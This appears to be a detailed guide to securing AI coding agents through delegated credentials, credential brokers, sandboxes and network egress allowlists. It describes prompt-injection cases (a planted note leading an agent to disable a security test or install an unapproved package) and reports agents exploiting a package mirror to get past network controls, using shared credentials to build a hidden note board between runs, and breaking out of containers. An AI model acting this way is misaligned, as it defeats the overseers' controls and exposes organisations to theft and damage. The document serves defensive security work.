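| Name in the target system's log | The employee | The agent | Both, if the system records both |
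| What the agent can reach | Everything the employee can | Whatever administrators gave the account, whoever is asking | Only what the employee, the agent and the token all permit |
| Main weakness | The log can't separate the agent's actions from the employee's | Someone with few rights can use the agent's | Every target system has to check the token properly |
| Where it fits | Closely supervised work on systems that offer nothing better | Scheduled or single-purpose jobs with a named owner | Work for one person across shared systems |

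OpenAI wants every enterprise agent to have a distinct identity, which companies must not treat as synonymous with an employee's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. It also criticises the common practice of running an agent on a laptop under the user's account, because the agent can then impersonate the user with all of their access. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show later that a particular person authorised a transaction. NIST singles out financial transactions and health records as areas that depend on it.

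Clinton takes a more permissive view of personal agents. At Anthropic, a single-purpose agent, such as the one for incident response, has a service account with no human identity attached. When an employee uses a chat interface or Claude Cowork, Anthropic's personal agent harness, the agent works under the employee's credential. The employee is accountable for the outcome, just as they are for anything else done with that credential.

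Clinton's argument is about responsibility, while NIST's is largely about evidence. An employer can reasonably hold an employee responsible for an email that an agent sent from the employee's account. But if the employee denies asking for it, an investigator still has to establish who sent it, and the mail system's log may show only the employee. Clinton accepts the need for this evidence and requires agent actions to be distinguishable from user actions in the company's central logs. When an agent uses a borrowed credential, that distinction depends on the harness's records. A separate identity also records the distinction in the target system's log, so a separate identity is safer wherever the target system supports one.

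Clinton sees the greatest difficulty between these two arrangements, where an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person isn't watching. Suppose a developer starts an agent before going home, and overnight it changes a shared customer database. The developer set the task but didn't see the change, the team that configured the agent didn't ask for the change, and the database's owner accepted a valid token. The owner of a service account answers for its actions, and an employee answers for a personal agent they supervise, but here each of the three parties can plausibly hold another responsible.

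Claude Cowork can end up in this position. Clinton says it increasingly runs in the cloud, where sessions can run without a user present.

OAuth delegation makes this middle arrangement easier to investigate, because the token records who made the request and which agent acted on it. Organisations still have to decide who is accountable, and the Five Eyes agencies advise them to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. One workable policy makes the employee accountable for the task as they set it, and the agent's named owner accountable for anything the agent does beyond that task.

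Separate identities also need upkeep. The agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any agent or key missing from it. They also warn against sharing a key among several agents. A team can usually build the registry on its existing identity system. Clinton wants agent identities issued and withdrawn in the same place as all other identities, and Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for automatically creating and removing accounts across systems.

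### The confused deputy

Service accounts are prone to a problem that Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described a compiler on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing file. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file. The user had no right to alter that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights instead, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

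The compiler needed its own authority to record statistics and the user's authority to write the user's output, but its request to open a file didn't specify which applied. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have made the compiler write to it.

An agent can make the same mistake as the compiler. The Five Eyes agencies describe an update agent with broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs.

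A delegated token would prevent this if the log system checked it. The token would name the employee, who has no right to delete firewall logs, so the system would refuse the deletion. The token is similar to Hardy's capability because the authority comes with the request instead of from the agent's standing rights.

Delegation does less against prompt injection. In the parser example, the developer is allowed to edit tests. If the agent follows a planted note and disables one, the token correctly names both the developer and the agent, and every identity check passes. The agent has still used the developer's authority to carry out a stranger's instruction. Naming both parties protects against requesters who lack rights, but the token's protection against hostile text comes from its narrow scope.

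### Why a valid credential can pay for the wrong thing

OpenAI describes an invoice agent that pays for a subscription renewal nobody authorised, although no attacker or unprivileged requester is involved. The agent's credential is valid, but OpenAI argues that a runtime credential does not give an agent authority for a task.

The payment system can enforce a limit on the agent if the token includes it. For example, the company might permit the agent to pay only invoices that match an approved purchase order. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST recommends for fine-grained access, allows an authorization request to contain details of this kind. The payment system must then also check that each invoice matches an approved purchase order.

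| Check | Invoice for an approved order | Subscription renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and unexpired? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the vendor on the permitted list? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the payment match an approved order? | Yes | No |
| Result | Paid | Refused and sent to a person |

Only the purchase-order check distinguishes the two payments. It works because the company has recorded the limits of the task in a system the agent cannot edit. If the agent could create purchase orders as well as pay invoices, it could authorise the renewal itself. A purchase order for last year's subscription might also match, so the check should include the order's period and unspent amount.

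When the renewal is legitimate, someone with authority to sign the contract has to approve it. Kasselman and colleagues say that the authorisation server has to issue a grant, for example after sending a prompt to the approver's phone, and that a click in the harness does not count as authorisation by itself. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such prompts is poorly suited to approvals needed in the middle of a task.

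People who get too many of these prompts start approving them without thinking, as happens with code reviews. NIST notes that attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with sign-in notifications. The invoice agent should therefore be able to pay matched invoices without asking and seek approval only for new commitments.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A model can reveal a password only if the password reaches its context. Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the model access to an agent's credentials because prompt injection could lead it to use or disclose them. The prohibition includes keys that users paste into a conversation. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information, and NIST points out that this could include a password. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

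Keeping a secret out of the prompt is not enough when the agent can run commands, because a command can read a settings file. A credential broker solves this by holding the secret outside the environment where the agent works. In one common design, the broker is a proxy:

1. The agent sends a request for a business system to the proxy, without the credential for that system.
2. The proxy identifies the workload and checks whether it may make this request.
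3. The proxy adds the real credential and forwards the request.
4. The business system replies through the proxy, and the agent receives the result but not the credential.

Anthropic uses this design for Claude Cowork's remote sessions. Clinton's principle is that the environment where the agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. He reports that an internal coding agent wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic as of July 2026. He says this is safe mainly because the agent runs in temporary virtual machines, separated from production keys, and a person reviews each change.

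The proxy prevents theft of the payment credential but not its misuse. A manipulated agent can't copy the credential to an attacker's server, but it can still request a payment through the proxy. A proxy that adds the credential to every request gives the agent all the access the credential carries, so step 2 needs rules about actions as well as destinations. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds the secrets for many agents, and its administrators need the same scrutiny as those who run the sign-on system.

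A harness on a laptop often has no broker. NIST finds that local deployments encourage people to keep static credentials in files. TechTarget's *How to fix cybersecurity's agentic AI identity crisis* reports that researchers found leaked API keys and OAuth tokens in plain text when they scanned internet-exposed deployments of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on users' own machines.

An operating system's keyring is a better place for credentials than the agent's settings folder. It encrypts them and releases them when the user is signed in. OpenAI (2026) says that when the company runs Codex for its own staff, it keeps the credentials for the command-line tool and MCP servers in the keyring by setting `cli_auth_credentials_store` and `mcp_oauth_credentials_store` to `keyring`. A stranger who obtains a copy of the settings folder gets no usable credentials. A hostile command running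 under the employee's account is harder to stop, because some keyrings release credentials to any program the signed-in user runs.

OpenAI also requires staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT and restricts access to the company's workspace, using the settings `forced_login_method` and `forced_chatgpt_workspace_id`. Employees can't run the approved harness on a personal account, and their activity appears in the company's compliance logs. These settings don't limit what the harness can do in the repository or the payment system. OpenAI shows them in Codex's ordinary configuration file, while the limits that users can't override are in a separate requirements file, so a team that copies the settings should test whether employees can change them.

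### How long a credential should last

Someone who steals a 90-day key when it is issued can use it for 90 × 24 = 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token stolen at issue. The ratio is the same for a theft at a random moment, when the key has an average of 45 days left and the token has 30 minutes.

A short credential lifetime helps most when an attacker doesn't find a leaked credential right away. If an agent writes its credential to a log and an attacker finds it a day later, a one-hour token will have expired, but a 90-day key may work for another 89 days.

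Exposure also grows in proportion to the number of repositories a credential opens. If the key opens 20 repositories for 2,160 hours and the token opens one repository for one hour, the key exposes 20 × 2,160 = 43,200 repository-hours, compared with one for the token. NIST notes that API keys typically give broad access to a service with no way to set finer limits, so long-lived keys also tend to have broad access.

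These figures measure an attacker's opportunity to do harm rather than the harm done. An attacker's program can copy a small database in minutes, long before a one-hour token expires. An attacker who controls the running agent can also keep requesting new tokens for as long as the server issues them. Short lifetimes mainly protect against someone using a stray copy of a token found in a log, backup or settings file.

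Short-lived tokens also give the company more chances to withdraw an agent's access. An agent that runs continuously for 90 days on one-hour tokens needs 2,160 of them, and each time the authorisation server can check that the software is unaltered, the task is still open and the employee still works there. With a 90-day key, the company decides only once, when it issues the key. Stopping a task doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens already issued for it, so a short lifetime also limits how long any token that wasn't cancelled stays usable.

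Binding a token to a key can help even more than shortening the token's lifetime. Under Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that NIST recommends, the sender has to prove that it holds the private key matching the token. A copied token is therefore useless without the key. This protection depends on keeping the private key from being copied too, preferably by storing it in hardware that prevents it from being exported.

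### Where the standards stand

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues explains how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol. The engineers who wrote it work for companies that sell identity products, cloud services or agents. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In June 2026, the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group discussed whether to adopt the draft. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), an area director supported the work but wanted the group to clear some of its backlog first.

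The working group has since adopted the draft. OpenAI's August guide still describes an individual draft, but by 9 September the IETF's page for the document by Kasselman and colleagues listed it as replaced by a working-group version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. The draft is not yet a standard, and a supplier that advertises compliance should say which version it follows.

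NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026, and it drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST released design tenets in October but has otherwise mostly been gathering views. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting more. The centre has yet to publish a draft project description, and it eventually plans a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories. The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, so a company whose website or suppliers' portal receives other people's agents is unlikely to get answers from it soon.

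The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents, and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. Its July 2026 edition ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. The client must store them under that server's identifier, never present them to another authorisation server, and register again if the server changes. A harness that ignored these rules could send one company's credential to a server run by someone else. Older clients may not follow the rules, so teams should check which edition their harness and servers support.

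Companies don't need to wait for new standards before replacing static keys. NIST says they can already use OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE to issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that only one system will accept. It is less settled how to handle approvals in the middle of a task and how to translate a task into permissions. A company that builds its own method for either should keep it separate from the rest of its identity system, so that it can replace that part when a standard arrives.

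## Running agents in containers and other sandboxes

A narrow token limits what an agent can do in the repository, but not what it can do on the developer's laptop. Commands the agent runs there can still read the developer's keys and change any file the developer can change. A sandbox removes much of this access, using limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces.

### What a sandbox restricts

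Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for almost everything outside their own memory. To open a file, start another program or contact a server, a program makes a system call, which is a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. A sandbox may restrict any of the following:

- Files: which ones a command can read, and which it can change or delete.
- Processes: which other running programs it can see or interfere with, and how much memory and processor time it can use.
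- System calls: which requests it can make at all. Blocking the ones it doesn't need also leaves an attacker less kernel code to exploit.
- Devices: whether it can use disks, cameras or other hardware directly.
- Network: whether it can connect to anything, and to what.

Everything a command starts inherits its restrictions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists `git`, package managers and test runners as examples of tools that stay inside the boundary when Codex launches them. In the parser example, the limits therefore also cover any code in the test files.

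Sandboxes also reduce approval prompts, because the harness can let the agent work freely inside the boundary and ask the user only when a command needs to cross it.

### Four kinds of sandbox

An operating-system sandbox runs commands directly on the developer's laptop, with the developer's own tools, under extra rules enforced by the kernel. Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Codex applies its sandbox by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on unless an administrator has done so. These sandboxes cover shell commands but not every tool. Anthropic also publishes a sandbox runtime, still a research preview, that applies the same kind of restrictions to the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers.

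A container gives programs their own file system and their own view of processes and the network. It starts from an image, a prepared set of files and tools. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. The tool gVisor reduces this exposure by handling a container's system calls in a second, less privileged kernel. On a Mac, containers share the kernel of a Linux virtual machine that Docker Desktop or a similar program supplies.

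A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, keeps only the parts needed to start quickly. Hostile code can reach the host only by breaking out of the software that runs the virtual machine. In January 2026, Docker released a version of Docker Sandboxes that gives each coding agent a microVM on macOS or Windows (Docker, 2026).

A provider-hosted environment applies the same techniques on the provider's machines. Codex cloud uses containers that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a set-up phase followed by an agent phase. The set-up phase can use the network and any configured secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent phase starts, and that phase is offline by default. Claude Code's cloud sessions use virtual machines that Anthropic manages.

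The approximate start-up times below come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), and the set-up ratings come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | MicroVM | Provider-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Rules in the host's kernel | Separate view of the system, shared kernel | Separate kernel | Separate machine |
| Start-up | 30 ms (bubblewrap) | 300 ms (Docker without root) | 100 ms (Firecracker) | Depends on the provider |
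| Local tools | The developer's own | Those in the image | Those in the image | Those installed during set-up |
| Shared with the host | Kernel, tools and, often, most readable files | Kernel and mounted folders | Mounted folders | Nothing on the laptop |
| Set-up effort | Minimal to low | Medium to high | High | None |

The table simplifies the ranking by strength. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since that depends on the attacks a team expects. The files an agent can read also matter. A container that holds only the project exposes fewer secrets than an operating-system sandbox that can read the whole home folder. Although Wang and Zheng built an operating-system sandbox, they recommend a microVM when hostile parties share a machine.

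### What isolation costs

Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on one Linux workstation. The command took about 6 milliseconds in their sandbox, Sandlock, which added about 5 of those milliseconds. In Docker it took about a quarter of a second, roughly 44 times as long as in Sandlock.

The delay from starting containers is more noticeable the more often they start. If an agent runs 30 commands in a minute and each gets a new container that takes 300 milliseconds to start, the agent spends 9 seconds of that minute waiting. If the whole session runs in one container, it waits 0.3 seconds once. Start-up time is therefore a reason to reuse a container across commands rather than to run the agent without one.

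Isolation can also slow the work itself. In the same tests, Docker handled about 76% as many database requests per second as the bare machine. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to 40% to the time for sequential file reads. These delays hardly mattered in that deployment because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The slower reads would probably matter more for a coding agent that repeatedly runs a large test suite.

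Rashidi's survey also describes two research systems. IsolateGPT separates the third-party apps an agent uses and makes them communicate through controlled interfaces. It added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. DeltaBox saves an agent's state and restores it in under 10 milliseconds by recording only what has changed, which makes it practical to undo a bad step. Each of these figures comes from a different workload, so they can't show which system is fastest.

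### Codex's modes

Codex has three sandbox modes for local work:

- In `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. The workspace is the current folder plus temporary folders, and network access is off by default.
- `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox.

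Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control and `read-only` for others, because version control makes unwanted edits easier to undo. For the parser bug, a developer could start in `read-only` while the agent looks for the cause, then switch to `workspace-write` for the fix.

When OpenAI runs Codex for its own staff, administrators use the `allowed_sandbox_modes` setting in its requirements file to permit only the two restricted modes. Its rules let some common commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval. A team that copies this arrangement should keep a list of the commands it exempts, because the sandbox doesn't limit them.

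Codex is replacing the modes with permission profiles, which are still in beta and can set read, write or deny access for each path. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that the two systems don't combine. If the older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally ignores the chosen profile, so a forgotten line can cancel a stricter policy. A managed list of allowed profiles prevents this.

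### Setting up the environment

A team has five choices to make, and the order matters because each depends on the ones before it.

Mounting a folder makes it available inside the sandbox. An agent fixing a bug needs the project folder and little else. A team should not mount the home folder, which usually contains keys, or the socket that controls Docker, because a program that can use that socket can start a new container with any host folder mounted.

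Operating-system sandboxes need the same decision in the form of read rules, and their defaults allow broad access. In its default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere. Claude Code's sandbox by default allows reading `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, where many developers keep keys, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* advises adding such paths to the `denyRead` setting. A Codex profile can restrict reading further by denying `:root`, the whole disk, and then allowing the workspace and `:minimal`, the system files that common tools need.

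Codex's `workspace-write` mode keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only because some project files contain instructions that other programs will run later. A Git hook, for example, is a script that runs when someone makes a commit. If the agent could write one, its code would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer made a commit. Git also stores commits in `.git`, so the agent needs approval to commit, or the developer can do it instead.

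Anthropic's runtime protects a narrower set of files, including Git hooks, the project's MCP configuration and shell start-up files. On Linux it lists these files only at launch, so it doesn't protect those in a repository that the agent clones later in the session. Neither product can lock everything that might run later, because an agent often has to edit build scripts as part of its task. The developer may then run those scripts on the laptop with full rights, so someone should read the changes first.

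**The agent should run as an ordinary user**, even inside a container, because root, the account with full privileges, gives hostile code more ways to attack the shared kernel. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start as root with permission prompts turned off.

Deleting the environment after each task also deletes anything harmful the agent installed there, but developers prefer to keep their set-up. Prasakis's own microVM sandbox, SideKernel, has a `save` command that carries settings and installed packages, including any malicious ones, into later sandboxes. It is safer to build a shared image from a reviewed list of tools and start each task from that.

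When an agent edits files through a writable mount, its changes reach the laptop immediately, before anyone can review them. If the agent works on its own copy of the repository instead, it can submit its changes as a draft pull request. The internal coding agent that Clinton describes at Anthropic works this way in disposable virtual machines, so a bad run wastes one machine and some of a reviewer's time.

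Once the environment is ready, the team should check that the sandbox starts. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it refuse to start, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators can enforce both settings, but they can't stop developers from adding commands to `excludedCommands`, which lists the commands that run unsandboxed, so that list needs regular checks.

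### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suited a coding agent. In September 2025, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

His team considered and rejected three Windows features. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, while an agent may run any tool a developer has. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the developer's files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity labels, which rank programs by trust, would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the machine.

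The team's first prototype needed no administrator rights. Windows attaches permissions to security identifiers, which normally stand for users or groups. Codex created an identifier that belonged to nobody, gave it write access to the project folder, and denied it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. It then started each command with a write-restricted token, so Windows allowed a write only if both the developer and an identifier on the token's list had permission. A command could therefore edit the parser but not the developer's other documents.

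The prototype's network limits were much weaker. Codex changed settings so that common tools sent their traffic to a dead address, and it put fake versions of some connection programs where commands would find them before the real ones. A program that ignored the settings could still connect directly. Wiesen calls these limits advisory and concludes that they would not withstand hostile code. Codex couldn't use the Windows firewall to enforce them because the firewall can't match rules to an invented identifier, and the commands were still running as the developer.

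With an administrator's approval, the current version of Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the offline one. A helper program starts each command under one of these accounts, and the write-restricted token still applies. At first, the new accounts can't read the developer's files, so set-up grants them read access to the developer's profile and other common folders. The sandbox now enforces controls on writes and network access, but read access remains broad.

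OpenAI keeps the prototype's design as a fallback called `unelevated`. If developers can't approve administrator prompts, their IT team should complete the set-up and check that the Windows sandbox setting is `elevated`.

### What agent frameworks and their users do

Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects, from small community tools to products of large AI companies. Wei fixed the list on 23 March 2026. Of these projects, 67 had open source code, and the study used other public material for the remaining three. AI agents searched each project under a fixed protocol, and human researchers checked the evidence and made the final classifications. In an audit of 15 projects, reviewers initially agreed on 94% of the recorded fields.

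| Isolation | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None: commands run directly on the host | 17% |
| Process separation: commands run in a child process with basic limits | 45% |
| Containers | 31% |
| WebAssembly, a format for running code inside a restricted runtime | 7% |

The 45% is hard to interpret because the study has no separate category for operating-system sandboxes. A child process with a memory limit can still read the user's keys, while one under Seatbelt may be unable to. Wei also reports that every project with container isolation had a policy engine, which checks actions against written rules, compared with 23% of the others. But the supporting figures are inconsistent. The study gives 89% as the share of projects with both features, although only 31% use containers, so its basic distribution is more useful than the associations it reports.

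These figures are shares of projects, not users, and a framework's sandbox protects only the people who turn it on. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. The survey was informal and drew on professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, so the numbers are only a rough signal. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble with ports and networking, 8 disliked setting everything up from scratch, and 7 found sharing files hard or slow. A company can remove much of the set-up work by maintaining the shared image itself.

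### Unwanted changes and flawed software

A sandbox doesn't check whether a permitted change is wanted, so in the parser example it would let the agent disable the security test. It also leaves the connection to the model open, so prompts and file contents still go to the model provider.

Access controls cover some of what a sandbox misses, but little research examines how well the two work together. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of them compares its mechanism with the other kind on a shared benchmark. A team therefore can't look up whether a container or a narrow, expiring permission would stop more of the same attacks, or how much using both would help. It can get a partial answer for its own systems by repeating the harmless-package test with only the sandbox active, then only the narrow credential, then both.

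The software that creates the boundary needs maintenance too. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) describes flaws in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. An attacker who could define a container could have escaped it and taken control of the host. In June 2026, Openwall (2026) carried a notice that researchers had found a similar need for repair in containerd, which manages containers: a malicious image could exhaust containerd's memory and shut it down. Both projects released fixes, but a machine is protected only if its owner installs them.

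Agents can look for such weaknesses themselves. In one benchmark in Rashidi's survey, capable models found and exploited known kinds of flaws planted in containers. Security teams should therefore patch container software promptly and keep the agent from editing the definition of its own container. OpenAI's sample Codex profile prevents such edits by making the `.devcontainer` folder read-only.

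## Limiting what an agent can reach over the network

A sandbox that holds only the project folder still contains source code and whatever keys the tests need. An attacker could plant text that persuades the agent to steal them. An egress allowlist blocks the environment from contacting any outside destination that isn't on the list. Clinton calls it the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who has taken over the agent still has to get the data out.

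Outbound limits also make it harder for an agent to download hostile code or attack another organisation, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agent fixing the parser bug follows the planted note and tries to install the unapproved package from the public registry. In a well-built environment, the request goes through six steps.

1. The install command tries to open a connection. A firewall lets the sandbox reach only the proxy, a server that forwards requests for other programs. A direct connection to anywhere else fails.
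2. The command asks the proxy for the registry by name.
3. The proxy looks up the name to find the registry's numerical network address. If the lookup fails, or the address belongs to an internal system, the proxy refuses the request.
4. The proxy compares the name with its policy. Deny rules come first, then allow rules, then the default for everything else.
5. The proxy allows the request, denies it, or holds it until a person or a reviewing model decides.
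6. The proxy logs the request and the decision.

The public registry is not on the company's list, so the proxy returns an error and the package never arrives.

The firewall rule in the first step enforces the limit. The early Windows version of the Codex sandbox had no such rule, so its network limits were only advisory. Clinton requires a proxy that the agent's environment can neither reconfigure nor bypass. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built such an arrangement in *Permission Denied* to test coding agents under company-style restrictions. Their proxy runs under the administrator account, and the firewall rule applies to the agent's account, so nothing the agent starts can stop the proxy or go around it.

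The lookup in step 3 needs its own check because a domain's owner can point the domain at any address, including one inside the company. Codex therefore blocks names that lead to private addresses, even when they are on the allowlist. OpenAI warns that this check is only best-effort. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the domain's owner changes the address between the check and the connection. A proxy can prevent this by connecting to the exact address it checked. OpenAI advises companies that expect DNS rebinding to enforce the limits at a lower layer too.

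### Building the allowlist

The destinations an agent needs are hard to guess, so a team should first observe normal work. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, can log the connections a policy would deny while still allowing them. A team can run it in this mode for a week or two of ordinary tasks and collect the destination names. Because the proxy blocks nothing during that time, the sandbox should hold no real secrets and the tasks should come from trusted repositories.

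The team then sorts the destinations by what the task requires. For the parser bug, the result might be:

| Destination | Why the agent would contact it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Company package registry | To install reviewed packages | Allow downloads |
| Company repository | To fetch the project and propose the fix | Allow, for the parser project only |
| Model service | To run the model | Allow for the harness, through a gateway |
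| Documentation for the parser's file format | To look up a rule | Ask |
| Public package registry | Because the planted note says to | Deny |
| File-sharing and text-posting sites | No legitimate reason | Deny |
| Production and other internal systems | No legitimate reason | Deny |

The default is to deny anything not in the table. An explicit deny rule for file-sharing sites is still useful because it keeps blocking them if someone later adds an overly broad allow rule.

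This list blocks the planted package. If a hostile package arrived by another route, the list would also stop it from sending keys to an unknown server. It does not block the disabled security test, because that reaches the repository by a permitted route.

Agents with different jobs need different lists of allowed destinations. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* describes, development agents can reach GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach Slack and Telegram. A single shared list would give every agent access to all four services.

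The right list can also change during a task. Setting up a project often requires downloads that the agent doesn't need later. The *Avalon-M1* proxy switches from the setup policy to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. It also closes every connection left open from setup, because the agent could otherwise keep using one that the new policy forbids.

Large services often change their IP addresses, so a firewall rule based on addresses soon blocks the wrong traffic. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, therefore calls for rules based on domain names.

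**Unfamiliar domains** are the hardest to handle well. A developer asked to approve one can rarely tell from its name whether it is safe. For agents that work unattended, it is more practical to deny the request, log it and have the list's owner review the refusals each week. The reviewer should check who can upload data to the domain as well as whether it is reputable. Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, or temporary entries will accumulate.

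### What an allowlist costs

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Their strictest policy combined a 205-domain allowlist, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web, with limits on files and privileges. The official solutions to 36 of the tasks needed a total of 30 outside domains, and the researchers deliberately left 21 of those domains off the list. The network limits alone still made only one task impossible, because the other tasks could be done with equivalent material from permitted sites.

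The network policy refused at least one request in 500 of 2,051 trials, and those trials averaged 10.5 refusals. A security team should expect many refusals with innocent causes in its logs, and would do better to investigate unusual patterns than each refusal.

Refusals also make runs more expensive. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the median cost of a run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when it couldn't download it. Limits on files and privileges applied at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the network limits.

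The researchers tested each environment before the agent started, and discarded it if a required test failed. A company can copy the three kinds of test they used:

- Attempt something the policy forbids, and confirm that it fails.
- Attempt to get around the policy, for example by using a numerical address instead of a name or by starting a second program.
- Attempt something the policy permits, and confirm that it works.

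### Codex and Claude Cowork

Setting `network_access` to `true` gives the commands that Codex runs unrestricted network access unless the `network_proxy` feature is also on. With both on, commands can reach only the domains that the policy allows, and an empty list allows none. The pattern `*.example.com` covers subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself.

For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Its published sample policy allows `login.microsoftonline.com` and `*.openai.com`, and blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text. The policy is in the requirements file, so users can't override it. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's own index, which reduces the agent's exposure to hostile live pages, but the company still recommends treating the results as untrusted. OpenAI also logs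 the proxy's decisions and uses them to find where the policy needs adjusting.

The sample sets `allow_local_binding` to `true` so that Codex can reach services on the same machine, but OpenAI's documentation describes this setting as opening private network addresses more widely. If a team copying the sample needs only one local service, an exact rule for that service is safer. With the setting off, Codex refuses to connect to a company registry that has a private address, even if the registry's name is on the allowlist, so the team needs an exception for that exact address.

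Claude Cowork's remote sessions send all traffic from the sandbox through a mandatory proxy that permits only listed destinations. Connectors, which link the agent to services such as email, use a separate proxy, so an agent with an email connector might still send data out in a message. Administrators can remove the "send" action and leave only drafting. Browser use and local file access go through the desktop app, so the laptop's network controls must cover that traffic.

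### What a list of domains misses

Most web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts everything between the program and the server. A network device that doesn't decrypt it can usually learn the destination, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that installing a package and sending data to an attacker look alike to a monitor that records only addresses, because both are connections to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

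One study compared two systems that use a language model to judge an agent's actions. The first could not read the web address or the content of requests, and it judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. The second, which was the researchers' own, could read both and made the same mistake in 2 of the attacks. The systems also differ in other ways, so access to this information may not explain the whole gap.

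To read the content of each request, the proxy has to decrypt it and then encrypt it again. The company installs its own certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust the proxy. The company can then write rules about the path and the type of request, for example allowing downloads from the registry but not uploads. The proxy also handles every password and document in readable form, which makes it a valuable target to attackers. Decrypting only the agents' traffic, and not employees' browsing, limits that exposure.

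An attacker can still receive stolen data through an allowed domain. Clinton reasons that an agent limited to domains the company chose cannot send data anywhere an attacker controls, but this is true only if outsiders cannot collect data through those domains. On a public code-hosting site, the company's repositories and an attacker's share one domain, so a rule that allows the domain allows both. The company can narrow the rule to its own projects or host the repository on a domain that only it uses.

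A related problem is that allowlisting a service can let an agent reach whatever that service can reach (GitLab, 2026). In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were allowed to connect to a package mirror (a local source of software packages) that had internet access. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in the mirror to get past the network controls. Agents had earlier used the mirror's shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs. A company registry therefore needs prompt security updates and its own allowlist, and agents should have read-only access to it. A registry that fetches any public package on request would also deliver the planted package in the parser example.

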